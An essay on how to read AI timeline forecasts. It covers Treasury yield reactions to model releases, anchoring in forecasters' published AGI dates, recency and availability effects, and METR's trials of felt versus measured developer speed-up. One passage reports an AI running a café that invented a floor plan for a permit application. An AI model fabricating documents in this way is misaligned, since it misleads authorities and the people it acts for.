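In the simple model, a fall in yields means that investors expect less growth, see extreme outcomes as less likely, or are more uncertain about growth. Uncertainty about growth compounds over time, so it should affect distant payments most, but Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern. If growth expectations explain the whole fall, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. It is hard to see why investors would become that much more pessimistic about growth when AI was improving faster than expected.

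Around releases, long-dated ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors lowered their expectations of inflation. Investors may also have come to see extinction or limitless wealth as less likely, but that alone can't explain the relative gain. Either outcome would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability should change both prices by the same proportion.

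In other theories, yields can fall when investors become more optimistic about AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes economist Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate drops to near zero. The gains from AI go mainly to owners of risky assets. Those who hold safe bonds may expect to consume less, so they save more. In Ricardo Caballero's theory, rich households save a larger share of their gains, which increases demand for safe assets. The asset manager PIMCO also thinks AI could lower interest rates for years, even if it eventually raises growth.

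*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, proposes that good AI news improves the US government's finances. Faster growth would bring in more tax, making Treasuries safer and lowering their yields. If so, the cost of insuring against a US government default should also fall around releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that five-year yields fell, but the cost of five-year insurance changed little.

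Even the direction of the update depends on which reading is correct. In the simple model, falling yields mean investors expect less from AI, or expect it later. Under Maresca's theory or the public finance theory, the same fall could mean they now expect powerful AI sooner.

### Open and closed models

Most of the models Andrews and Farboodi studied are closed, meaning that the company does not release the model's weights, or internal parameters. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026, first released in December 2025) compares 24 closed releases with 23 open ones. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, thirty-year Treasury yields had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points, while after an open one they had risen by 11 to 15. Pooling all 47 releases gives an effect close to zero.

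The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The rise after open releases was less certain, and in some tests was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Björkegren also divided the releases by user ratings, distance from the best model of the time, and the direction of the same Metaculus forecast, and compared Chinese open models with others. None of these divisions made a consistent difference.

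This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer timelines from bond yields. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so one would expect their releases to move yields in the same direction but by less, not in the opposite direction. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more companies to invest in AI, which would raise the demand for borrowing. Yields would then reflect who can use the technology as well as how fast it is improving.

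Björkegren calculates that the releases in the 2025 version together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged around 4.25%. A shift that large from AI releases alone is difficult to believe. Including open models also resolves this problem, because opposite effects from open and closed models would largely cancel out.

Andrews and Farboodi later added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open. Yields still fell around "faster" releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

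### Judging the size of the reaction

If the falls in yields are not due to chance or other news, investors treat major releases as news about the wider economy. It is harder to tell whether they react by the right amount, because the bond data contain no benchmark for that. Having money at stake doesn't guarantee a proportionate response, since option traders also have money at stake and option prices move too much when expiry is far off.

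Yields were still lower six weeks after release, which is evidence against a brief overreaction. A slower reversal would be hard to detect, however, because the next major release often comes within those six weeks.

The average fall is a little suspicious, because investors who knew that yields tend to drop around releases could buy bonds well beforehand, and the drop would happen then. Yield changes around releases should average zero, like a consistent forecaster's updates, apart from any reward for bearing risk. A persistent fall could mean that investors kept underestimating the same development. It could also be luck, since 30 releases are a small sample and investors may have allowed for a rare release that didn't occur but would have sent yields sharply up.

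Yields are even less informative about the date investors expect. An extreme outcome would affect a bond that pays out in 2056 equally whether it came in 2040 or 2050, because both dates are before the payment. Comparing bonds of many maturities could in principle reveal the probability for each period, but only if nothing else affected their yields. Around "faster" releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, starting at two years. Expectations about AGI in the 2030s can't easily explain that pattern, but a change in the near-term economic outlook could.

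The model behind the belief estimates doesn't provide a date either, because Andrews and Farboodi have to assume how many years will pass before AI affects growth. They choose the number that best fits the shape of the yield data, which was four years in the 2025 version and ten in the 2026 version. The 2026 version uses a different set of bonds, so the increase is not evidence that investors' timelines became six years longer.

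## Anchoring to previously stated dates

A forecaster's published date can influence their next one. Psychologists call the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, even one that carries no information, "anchoring". In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

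People can also anchor on a number they produced themselves. The same article describes high-school students who had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 for the same numbers in the opposite order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

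In the wheel experiment, a 55-point difference between anchors produced a 20-point difference between answers, so the anchor had a weight of about 36%. Suppose a forecaster with a median of 2060 learns something that supports 2030 but gives the old median the same weight. The new median will be 2041. If the forecaster reconsiders twice more without learning anything else, each time giving the previous median that weight, it will move to 2034 and then to 2031. One piece of news will have caused three revisions in the same direction, which is the pattern Nordhaus's test is meant to detect.

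An old forecast contains real information, unlike a number spun on a wheel, and Bayes' rule includes that information through the prior. A forecaster who anchors counts it twice, by working out what all the evidence supports, old and new, and then moving back towards the last published number.

Forecasters may also keep a date to protect their reputation, because changing it could look fickle or disappoint people who liked the old one. Or they may have learned little, in which case keeping the date is correct. An anonymous forecast or a private bet could reveal a concern for reputation but not anchoring, because an anchored forecaster sincerely believes the date. Someone who has really learned little should be able to name observations that would have changed their mind.

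### Plotting the stated date

A simple way to read a forecaster's record is to plot each predicted date against the day the forecaster gave it. The slope is how many years the predicted date moves per calendar year.

| Slope | Meaning | How a consistent forecaster could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | The date is moving nearer | Progress is faster than expected |
| 0 | The date is fixed | Progress follows the trend behind the forecast |
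| 1 | AGI stays equally far away | The yearly chance of arrival is constant |
| Above 1 | AGI is getting further away | Progress disappoints, or failures lower the yearly chance |

A consistent forecaster could produce any of these slopes, so the slope alone doesn't show a bias. The duration of the pattern and the closeness of the date can help in judging whether there is one.

Keeping the same median date becomes harder to justify as that date approaches. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within five years, spread evenly over those years. If it hasn't arrived after one year, keeping the median unchanged requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favour of arrival by the original date. The combined ratio has to be 2.5 after three years and 10 after four and a half. By then the forecaster should be able to point to strong signs that the milestone is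 close.

A slope of one, where the forecast date moves one year later each year, is most suspicious when the forecast wait is short. If sound forecasts always put the median m years away, the chance that T years pass without arrival is 2^(−T/m). Over ten years, that chance is about one in a thousand if the forecast is always "one year away", but 71% if it is always "twenty years away". Ten years without arrival is therefore very weak evidence against the twenty-year forecasts.

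### Kokotajlo's medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI, which it now defines as TED-AI. The table adds the project's two later updates. Where a date is given only as a year, the waits are calculated using the middle of that year, as in the project's own chart.

| Stated | Median for AGI | Years away | Basis or reported reason |
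|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | Stated for a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 | |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | 7 | |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | While working at OpenAI |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | Same date as in 2023 and 2024 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 | A new argument based on benchmarks |
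| April 2025 | 2028 | 3.2 | Publication of *AI 2027* |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 | After a conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 | Faster progress in coding |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across authors) | About 1 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

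The steepest drop in the forecast, twenty years within 2020, may be partly due to a change of milestone from AGI to a point of no return, which could come before AGI.

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI did not change between December 2022 and January 2025. If he had spread his first 50% evenly over the period to mid-2027, two years without AGI would have reduced his probability of AGI by mid-2027 to about 35%. He would then have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 to return to 50%. GPT-4 and the first reasoning models came out in those two years and could plausibly have provided it. The required ratio would be smaller if he had expected AGI to come late in the period. Rounding to whole years could also hide a drift of almost a year in his median.

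In February 2025, Kokotajlo said that an argument by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him to move his forecast to 2028. He added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. He seems to have absorbed some evidence before he changed his forecast, as one would expect from anchoring, though he might also have needed the argument to see what the evidence meant.

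*AI 2027* came out two months later and still placed the intelligence explosion in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the year because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". Anchoring does not explain this, because he had changed his belief and only the document had stayed the same. But the year in the title was the date many readers remembered.

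When the AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported a long delay in its forecast. According to the project, some compared the year it had previously considered most likely with the new model's output, and some presented a result based on Lifland's parameters as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

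The model's date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mostly because of remodelling. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year shift, which uses Lifland's parameters. A lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated added about two years. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added one year, and including the computing power needed for experiments added another. Changes to other parameters added the final year, of which only 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters predicted.

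A forecaster who finds an error should correct it, even without any news about AI. The old model contained a bug and an implicit assumption that software improvements don't get harder to find. Anyone who took the later date as evidence that AI progress had fallen three to five years behind expectations would have misread it.

In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his AGI median moved earlier by about the same amount. By then the AI Futures Project had found that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, a pace that also implied AC in 2028. By August his AC median was November 2027.

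In November, Lifland and colleagues returned to 2027 in their title, but the year now referred to SAR instead of AGI. Lifland and Kokotajlo reached the same conclusion about SAR, which is some evidence that the old date hadn't pulled Kokotajlo back. Lifland's AGI median had never been earlier than 2031 in the published series, so an attachment to his own earlier dates would have pushed him toward a later year. The evidence is limited because the two worked together on the update.

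Lifland's record looks more like anchoring. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and he then moved it earlier five times in a row, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. The anchored forecaster in the earlier example would make a similar series of revisions after a single piece of news, but Lifland received new evidence between revisions, including faster progress than he expected on MATH, MMLU and RE-Bench. The dates alone don't show whether he responded fully to each result or was still catching up with earlier ones. He moved his median later, to 2035, in November 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

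### Company leaders' dates

Anthropic kept the same forecast date through 2025. In March, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Jack Clark, one of the company's leaders, confirmed in September that this was still roughly its view. Over those six months, the time left until the forecast date fell from almost two years to about sixteen months.

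An intermediate forecast had come due by then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research thought this had not happened, although the situation was complicated. A missed intermediate forecast is a reason to move the final date later, but this miss is only weak evidence because the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work.

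The essay put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. Anthropic's own probability was unclear, since some of its statements sounded like more than 50% and others more like 25%. If Anthropic meant 50%, the arrival of powerful AI by then would favour its view over the essay's by a ratio of about 8, while non-arrival would favour the essay's view by only about 1.9. One failed forecast would therefore not show that Anthropic had been unreasonable. The essay suggested waiting until July 2027 before calling the prediction clearly false.

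By the end of 2026 the date looked much less extreme than it had a year earlier, given what the AI Futures Project now expected for 2027. Anthropic's leaders may have kept it because they could see internal progress that outsiders couldn't, or because an early date helps a company attract investors and staff, and the unchanged date is consistent with both explanations.

Amodei's earlier forecasts look more like a slipping timeline, but they are for different milestones. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI resembling a generally well-educated human could be two or three years away. In January 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The second milestone is much harder, so the later date does not show that his timeline slipped.

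Elon Musk's record is easier to judge. Gizmodo reports that in late 2024 he predicted AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. No such system existed by then. He has also said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away. His predicted date for them has moved back about a year for each year that passed (a slope close to one), and the wait has stayed very short. Sound forecasts would almost never show both patterns for so long.

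When someone repeats a forecast such as "within five years" without shortening the period, the predicted date moves one year later for each year that passes, which is a slope of one. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Readers need to convert such forecasts to calendar dates straight away if they want to check them later. Todd found that leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the near future, which is a reason not to dismiss their dates just because they are repeated.

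### Predictions about twenty years ahead

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

This finding, often summarised as "AGI is always twenty years away", compares predictions by different people at different times, so it doesn't show that individuals kept postponing their own dates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has called two decades a sweet spot for predictions of radical change, because it is near enough to attract attention and far enough away for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible. The pattern could also arise if people who expect AGI in two hundred years seldom publish a date.

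The failures also don't prove that a twenty-year median was unreasonable. Even if it had been sound throughout the sixty years from 1950, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that the predicted AI would not arrive in that time.

Forecasters who use the same method can also revise their dates very differently. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all compared computers' speed with estimates for the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, was still predicting 2028 in 2023.

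Kokotajlo may have made errors, but his record does not fit the pattern of always forecasting a date a comfortable twenty years away. Over eight years, the wait he predicted fell from about 52 years to about one, although it lengthened in 2025.

### What public records leave out

Kokotajlo moved his date later within months of publishing the scenario *AI 2027*, so neither anchoring nor concern for his reputation can have kept his forecast at 2027. Newspapers treated the revision as a retreat, so other forecasters might hesitate to publish one.

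It is much harder to tell from records whether a revision was the right size, because they rarely include all the evidence. In December 2025 Kokotajlo mentioned private information that favoured somewhat shorter timelines. He planned to revisit it within one to three months and expected to move his forecast earlier then. By the averaging rule, he may have needed to move it already. But he had listed the information among the considerations behind his forecast, so the stated date may already have reflected some of it.

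Forecasters may not remember why they changed their dates. In the AI Futures Project's history, Lifland wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he moved to 2038 and then to 2035, though he thought the second move came at least partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Beliefs can also shift without new evidence. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster said their medians were close to Kokotajlo's for some milestones and to Lifland's for others. After thinking more carefully, they moved towards slightly longer timelines and admitted that their views were not very stable.

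If forecasters anchor to dates they have already published, newcomers with the same evidence should give dates further in the direction of recent news. Brendan Halstead published his first forecast with the AI Futures Project in August 2026, and his AC median fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. One newcomer's forecast can't settle the question, especially since he used his colleagues' model. A survey could compare many newcomers with returning respondents.

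### Forecasting afresh

The most direct remedy is to make a new forecast before looking at the old one. The forecaster writes down probabilities for several fixed dates, using all the current evidence, then compares them with the previous numbers. If the two differ, the forecaster should look for the evidence or change in reasoning that explains the gap. If nothing explains it, both forecasts may be noisy estimates based on the same evidence, and averaging them is sensible.

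Waiting between the two attempts helps. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that averaging two guesses by the same person gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of a second person's opinion when the guesses came one after the other, and roughly a third when they were three weeks apart. People probably remember less of their first answer by then.

Forecasters who use a model can choose its parameters before seeing the date it produces. The AI Futures Project tried to do this in August 2026 because its members worried about unconsciously choosing values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland made an exception and looked at the results of a simplified version first. The method only partly protects against this bias, since someone who knows the model well can guess which values lead to a later date.

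Stating in advance what would change the forecast also helps, because it gives readers something to check besides the date. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would move his forecast earlier if time horizons kept growing at their current pace, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. If revenue only doubled, he would take that as evidence for longer timelines. By April, time horizons had continued to grow fast and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, so he moved his forecast earlier, as he had said he would.

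Intermediate predictions do the same for a single distant date. Anthropic had published few, so Redwood Research worked out what Anthropic's timeline would require. AI would have to make research engineers almost 3 times as fast by June 2026 and about 5 times as fast by September. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding only twice as fast, which would be well behind this schedule. Cotra's later estimate of a tenfold labour uplift would be ahead of it. The schedule at least gives the two sides a quantity they could try to measure before July 2027.

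A forecaster can also revise a stated date by comparing an old scenario with what has happened since. Kokotajlo checks how fast events are moving compared with *AI 2027* and adjusts the remaining dates to match. In August, 75% of the scenario's pace implied AC in mid-2027, and 60% implied early 2028. This method updates the old forecast with new evidence, but it still assumes that events will follow the scenario's order and relative timing. Making a fresh forecast also helps test that assumption.

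## First-hand impressions and recent news

Anchoring keeps a forecast near an old date, but a vivid recent experience can move it too far. One such error is the availability effect, in which people judge something to be more common or more likely because examples come easily to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman played people a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other participants recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

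A recency effect occurs when information gets extra weight because it came last. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion* (1959), Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented students with a damages trial in two blocks, one containing all the plaintiff's evidence and the other all the defendant's. Students who waited a week between the blocks and gave their opinion straight after the second tended to favour the side they had heard last. If they waited another week before giving their opinion, the order made no clear difference. Someone who tries a new model on launch day and revises a forecast that evening is more like the students who gave their opinion straight away.

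Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, and a new model gets exactly the benchmark scores they expected. They then ask it for a program they have wanted for years, and the program works the first time. The scores already implied that the model could write programs like this, so the session might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which would raise the forecast to 34%. If the session feels like stronger evidence and the forecaster uses a ratio of 3, the forecast will jump to 56%. An absurd mistake in the same session could push the forecast just as far the other way.

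### Forecasters who cite an impression

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made up a joke and asked Google's PaLM model why it was funny. According to Will Knight's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer* (2023), in Wired, PaLM's clear explanation astonished him, because he had been telling people for years that AI would not be able to do this for a long time. In March 2023 he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. He also had a theoretical reason for the change, having come to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains do.

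Hinton's test of whether a model could explain a joke was better evidence than most first impressions. He had specified the test years in advance, and he used a joke he had just invented, which could not have been in the training data. But he used only one joke, and Google had already published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022. Anyone who had read and believed those examples would have learned little from trying the test themselves.

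Kokotajlo also relied on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6 when he cut his time horizon requirement for AC from three years to one. Benchmarks can't settle this number because they measure a model's time horizon, not the horizon needed to replace a company's programmers. Practical experience is relevant to that requirement, but the AI Futures Project gives only the model's "impressiveness" as the reason for the change, so readers can't tell what Opus 4.6 did that a model with its measured horizon should not have been able to do.

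The project also gave some weight to other people's impressions. Several AI company researchers whom its members respect kept predicting that automated AI research would come soon, and sooner than the project expected. The project counts the existence of such researchers as weak evidence for AC by 2029, since there would have been good reason to doubt it if nobody at the companies had thought it possible.

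Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more because of news than personal use. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic and figures from the companies, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude led over 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But he calls the speed of progress in mathematics a really important update. In three years, AI had gone from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

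A famous proof is easy to remember, so it could influence a forecast more than it should. But Patel gives reasons for thinking it bears on AI research. Today's models are best at well-defined problems, where they can persistently combine ideas from different fields and check the results. Mathematicians also want new concepts, which AI has rarely produced. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, and Patel argues that they have needed little new theory to find them. If he is right, the kind of mathematics AI does well is more like AI research than like the rest of mathematics.

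Wiblin had not changed his timeline when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, because he already assumed AI would become superhuman at mathematics. He wanted to see progress on messy work. The later results were much stronger, but someone who shares his assumption would still learn less from them than Patel did. Wiblin and Patel also disagree about how closely AI research resembles proving theorems. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a training method can take days of scarce computing power.

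Other people's first-hand experience pointed the opposite way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day says he sees nothing of the kind. Patel replies that he uses it daily too, and that he has long argued that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. The reader may be right about his own job, but that may not count for much against Patel's forecast. If most offices would look the same today whether AI research was two years from automation or ten, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

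### The mood from 2024 to 2026

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produces Wiblin's podcast, describes how opinion in the AI industry swung back and forth. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, caused great excitement in late 2024 and early 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. In the second half of 2025, expectations fell below where they had been before the reasoning models arrived.

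The disappointment was partly a response to technical evidence. Many people had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models good at tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event, but this mostly didn't happen. One senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this failure had lengthened their timeline, because it closed off a plausible route to very fast progress. Greenblatt's longer timelines after GPT-5 were also based on an argument about what had failed to happen.

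In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to get right. Two months later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, he tried the new agents and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Tens of thousands of others reacted similarly over the winter.

| Period | Mood | Capability measures |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Excitement about reasoning models | The ECI starts rising two to three times as fast |
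| Second half of 2025 | Disappointment, with GPT-5 widely seen as a flop | GPT-5 falls in the middle of the faster trend |
| December 2025 to mid-2026 | Excitement about coding agents | The ECI keeps its faster pace, and time horizons double about every four months |

The measures in the table come from Wiblin's and 80,000 Hours' accounts. Wiblin notes that other analyses of the ECI data show a smaller acceleration, but none shows progress slowing in late 2025, when the mood was at its worst.

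Steady progress can produce a sudden change in what users experience. Suppose a programming job takes 50 steps, an error at any step ruins it, and each new model halves the error rate.

| Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 8% | 2% |
| 4% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 78% |

If handing over the job is worthwhile only when the model succeeds more than half the time, the first three models seem useless and the fourth seems like a breakthrough. Wiblin gives much the same explanation for Opus 4.5. Users who then started delegating work were right about its usefulness, but they would have been wrong to conclude that progress had sped up. A forecaster tracking the error rate could have predicted their excitement.

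In February 2026, 80,000 Hours judged that the swing towards calm in 2025 had probably gone too far and that the swing back was probably going too far as well. Wiblin moved his own timeline by only about a year in the first half of 2026, though he described the change in mood as a 180-degree turn. He treated the early arrival of useful agents as an update because he had not expected it. The continued doubling of time horizons impressed him, but he had expected it, so he did not count it as an update.

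The AI Digest survey took place near the peak of the first wave of excitement, and its capability forecasts turned out about right. Its respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30 billion. One year of near-term forecasts can't show whether their AGI dates were sound, but there is no sign that excitement inflated their forecasts for that year.

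### Felt and measured speed

People who use a tool every day can still be wrong about how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

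| | Effect of AI on time per task | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured effect was 2% to 39% more time. Even if the true increase was only 2%, the developers' estimate after the trial was 22 percentage points too optimistic, and weeks of experience had barely changed their minds. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine learning experts 38%.

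The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They misjudged how much difference AI made, which nobody can observe directly because a developer does each task only once. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

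The slowdown itself may not apply elsewhere, because these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues thought that AI could still save a lot of time on new or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help in this setting too.

A second trial, which began in August 2025, suggests that AI tools saved developers time. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back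 some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

This could hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would shorten seven of them by 10% and the other three by 70%. The total saving is 28%, but if the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more of the people who valued AI most. The two trials therefore can't show how much faster AI made developers over the year, and the second doesn't show whether the gap between felt and measured speed has closed.

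Because people were refusing to work without AI, METR has since given every participant a model and varied which one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a real difference between the two models, but it was measured on only one task, which a computer can easily score.

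Surveys still produce larger numbers. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked a convenience sample of 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. For example, someone might use AI to spend an hour building an elaborate dashboard that they would never have spent a week on without it. METR looked closely at the seven people who estimated at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though they may also have overcorrected.

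Self-reported benefits from AI can fall while the technology improves. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. AI is unlikely to have become that much less useful while models were getting better. The respondents may have been different people, or developers may have raised their standard for what counts as time saved.

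A programmer could correctly notice a large improvement in their own speed that their company's customers would hardly see. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back.

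### What hands-on use can reveal

The trial is strong evidence against trusting developers' sense of how much AI speeds them up, but much weaker evidence against other kinds of impression. A developer has to imagine doing the work without AI to know how much time it saved, but only has to look at the result to notice that a model finished a job that every earlier model had failed.

Users can also see things that benchmarks leave out, such as whether an agent understands a vague request, recovers from its own mistakes and can be left alone for an afternoon. These abilities matter for AC, and users' observations of them are becoming more important as evidence because the best models have reached the top of METR's scale. In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Wiblin quotes, wrote that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI was not coming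 soon.

The programmers who got excited in December 2025 may also have been right before the data showed it. Anyone who shortened their timeline after a few days with Opus 4.5 did so eleven months before METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Careful study of the published measures did not reveal the speed-up as quickly. In July, Wiblin saw that Anthropic's index had jumped with Mythos and then returned to its old rate, and concluded that the jump probably came from training a much larger model. He warned that he had only two data points, and METR's fuller data later favoured a lasting acceleration.

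Still, the early users should not get full credit for this. Someone thrilled by every major release will be early whenever progress speeds up, and wrong the rest of the time. Many of the same people had tried and dismissed the agents of autumn 2025 shortly before the change. Opus 4.5 may also have crossed the threshold of usefulness on the existing trend, and they would have been just as excited if it had.

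Direct observation can reveal weaknesses too. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them. Wiblin counts AI's continued difficulty with messy work as his one update towards longer timelines in 2026. The café's bank balance, which fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, is better evidence than the more memorable eggs. It still needs to be compared with the results of cafés run by people, many of which also fail.

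### Writing down expectations first

A forecaster can find out how much a session with a new model taught them by recording their expectations beforehand. They choose ten tasks from their own work, including some that the current best model fails, and estimate how many the new one will complete. Suppose they give the model a 60% chance of completing each task if progress is on trend and an 80% chance if it is ahead of trend. If the model completes eight, the likelihood ratio in favour of faster progress is 2.5, assuming the tasks are independent. A forecaster who gave faster progress a 20% chance should raise that to 38%. The effect on a forecast arrival date would be smaller, because a faster trend might not last.

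With the list, they also have to count the two failures, which they might otherwise forget. If they ran the old model on the same tasks and compared the results without knowing which model produced which, they would see how much of the excitement comes from the new model and how much from finally trying a good task. The trial by Miller and Campbell suggests waiting a week before changing the forecast.

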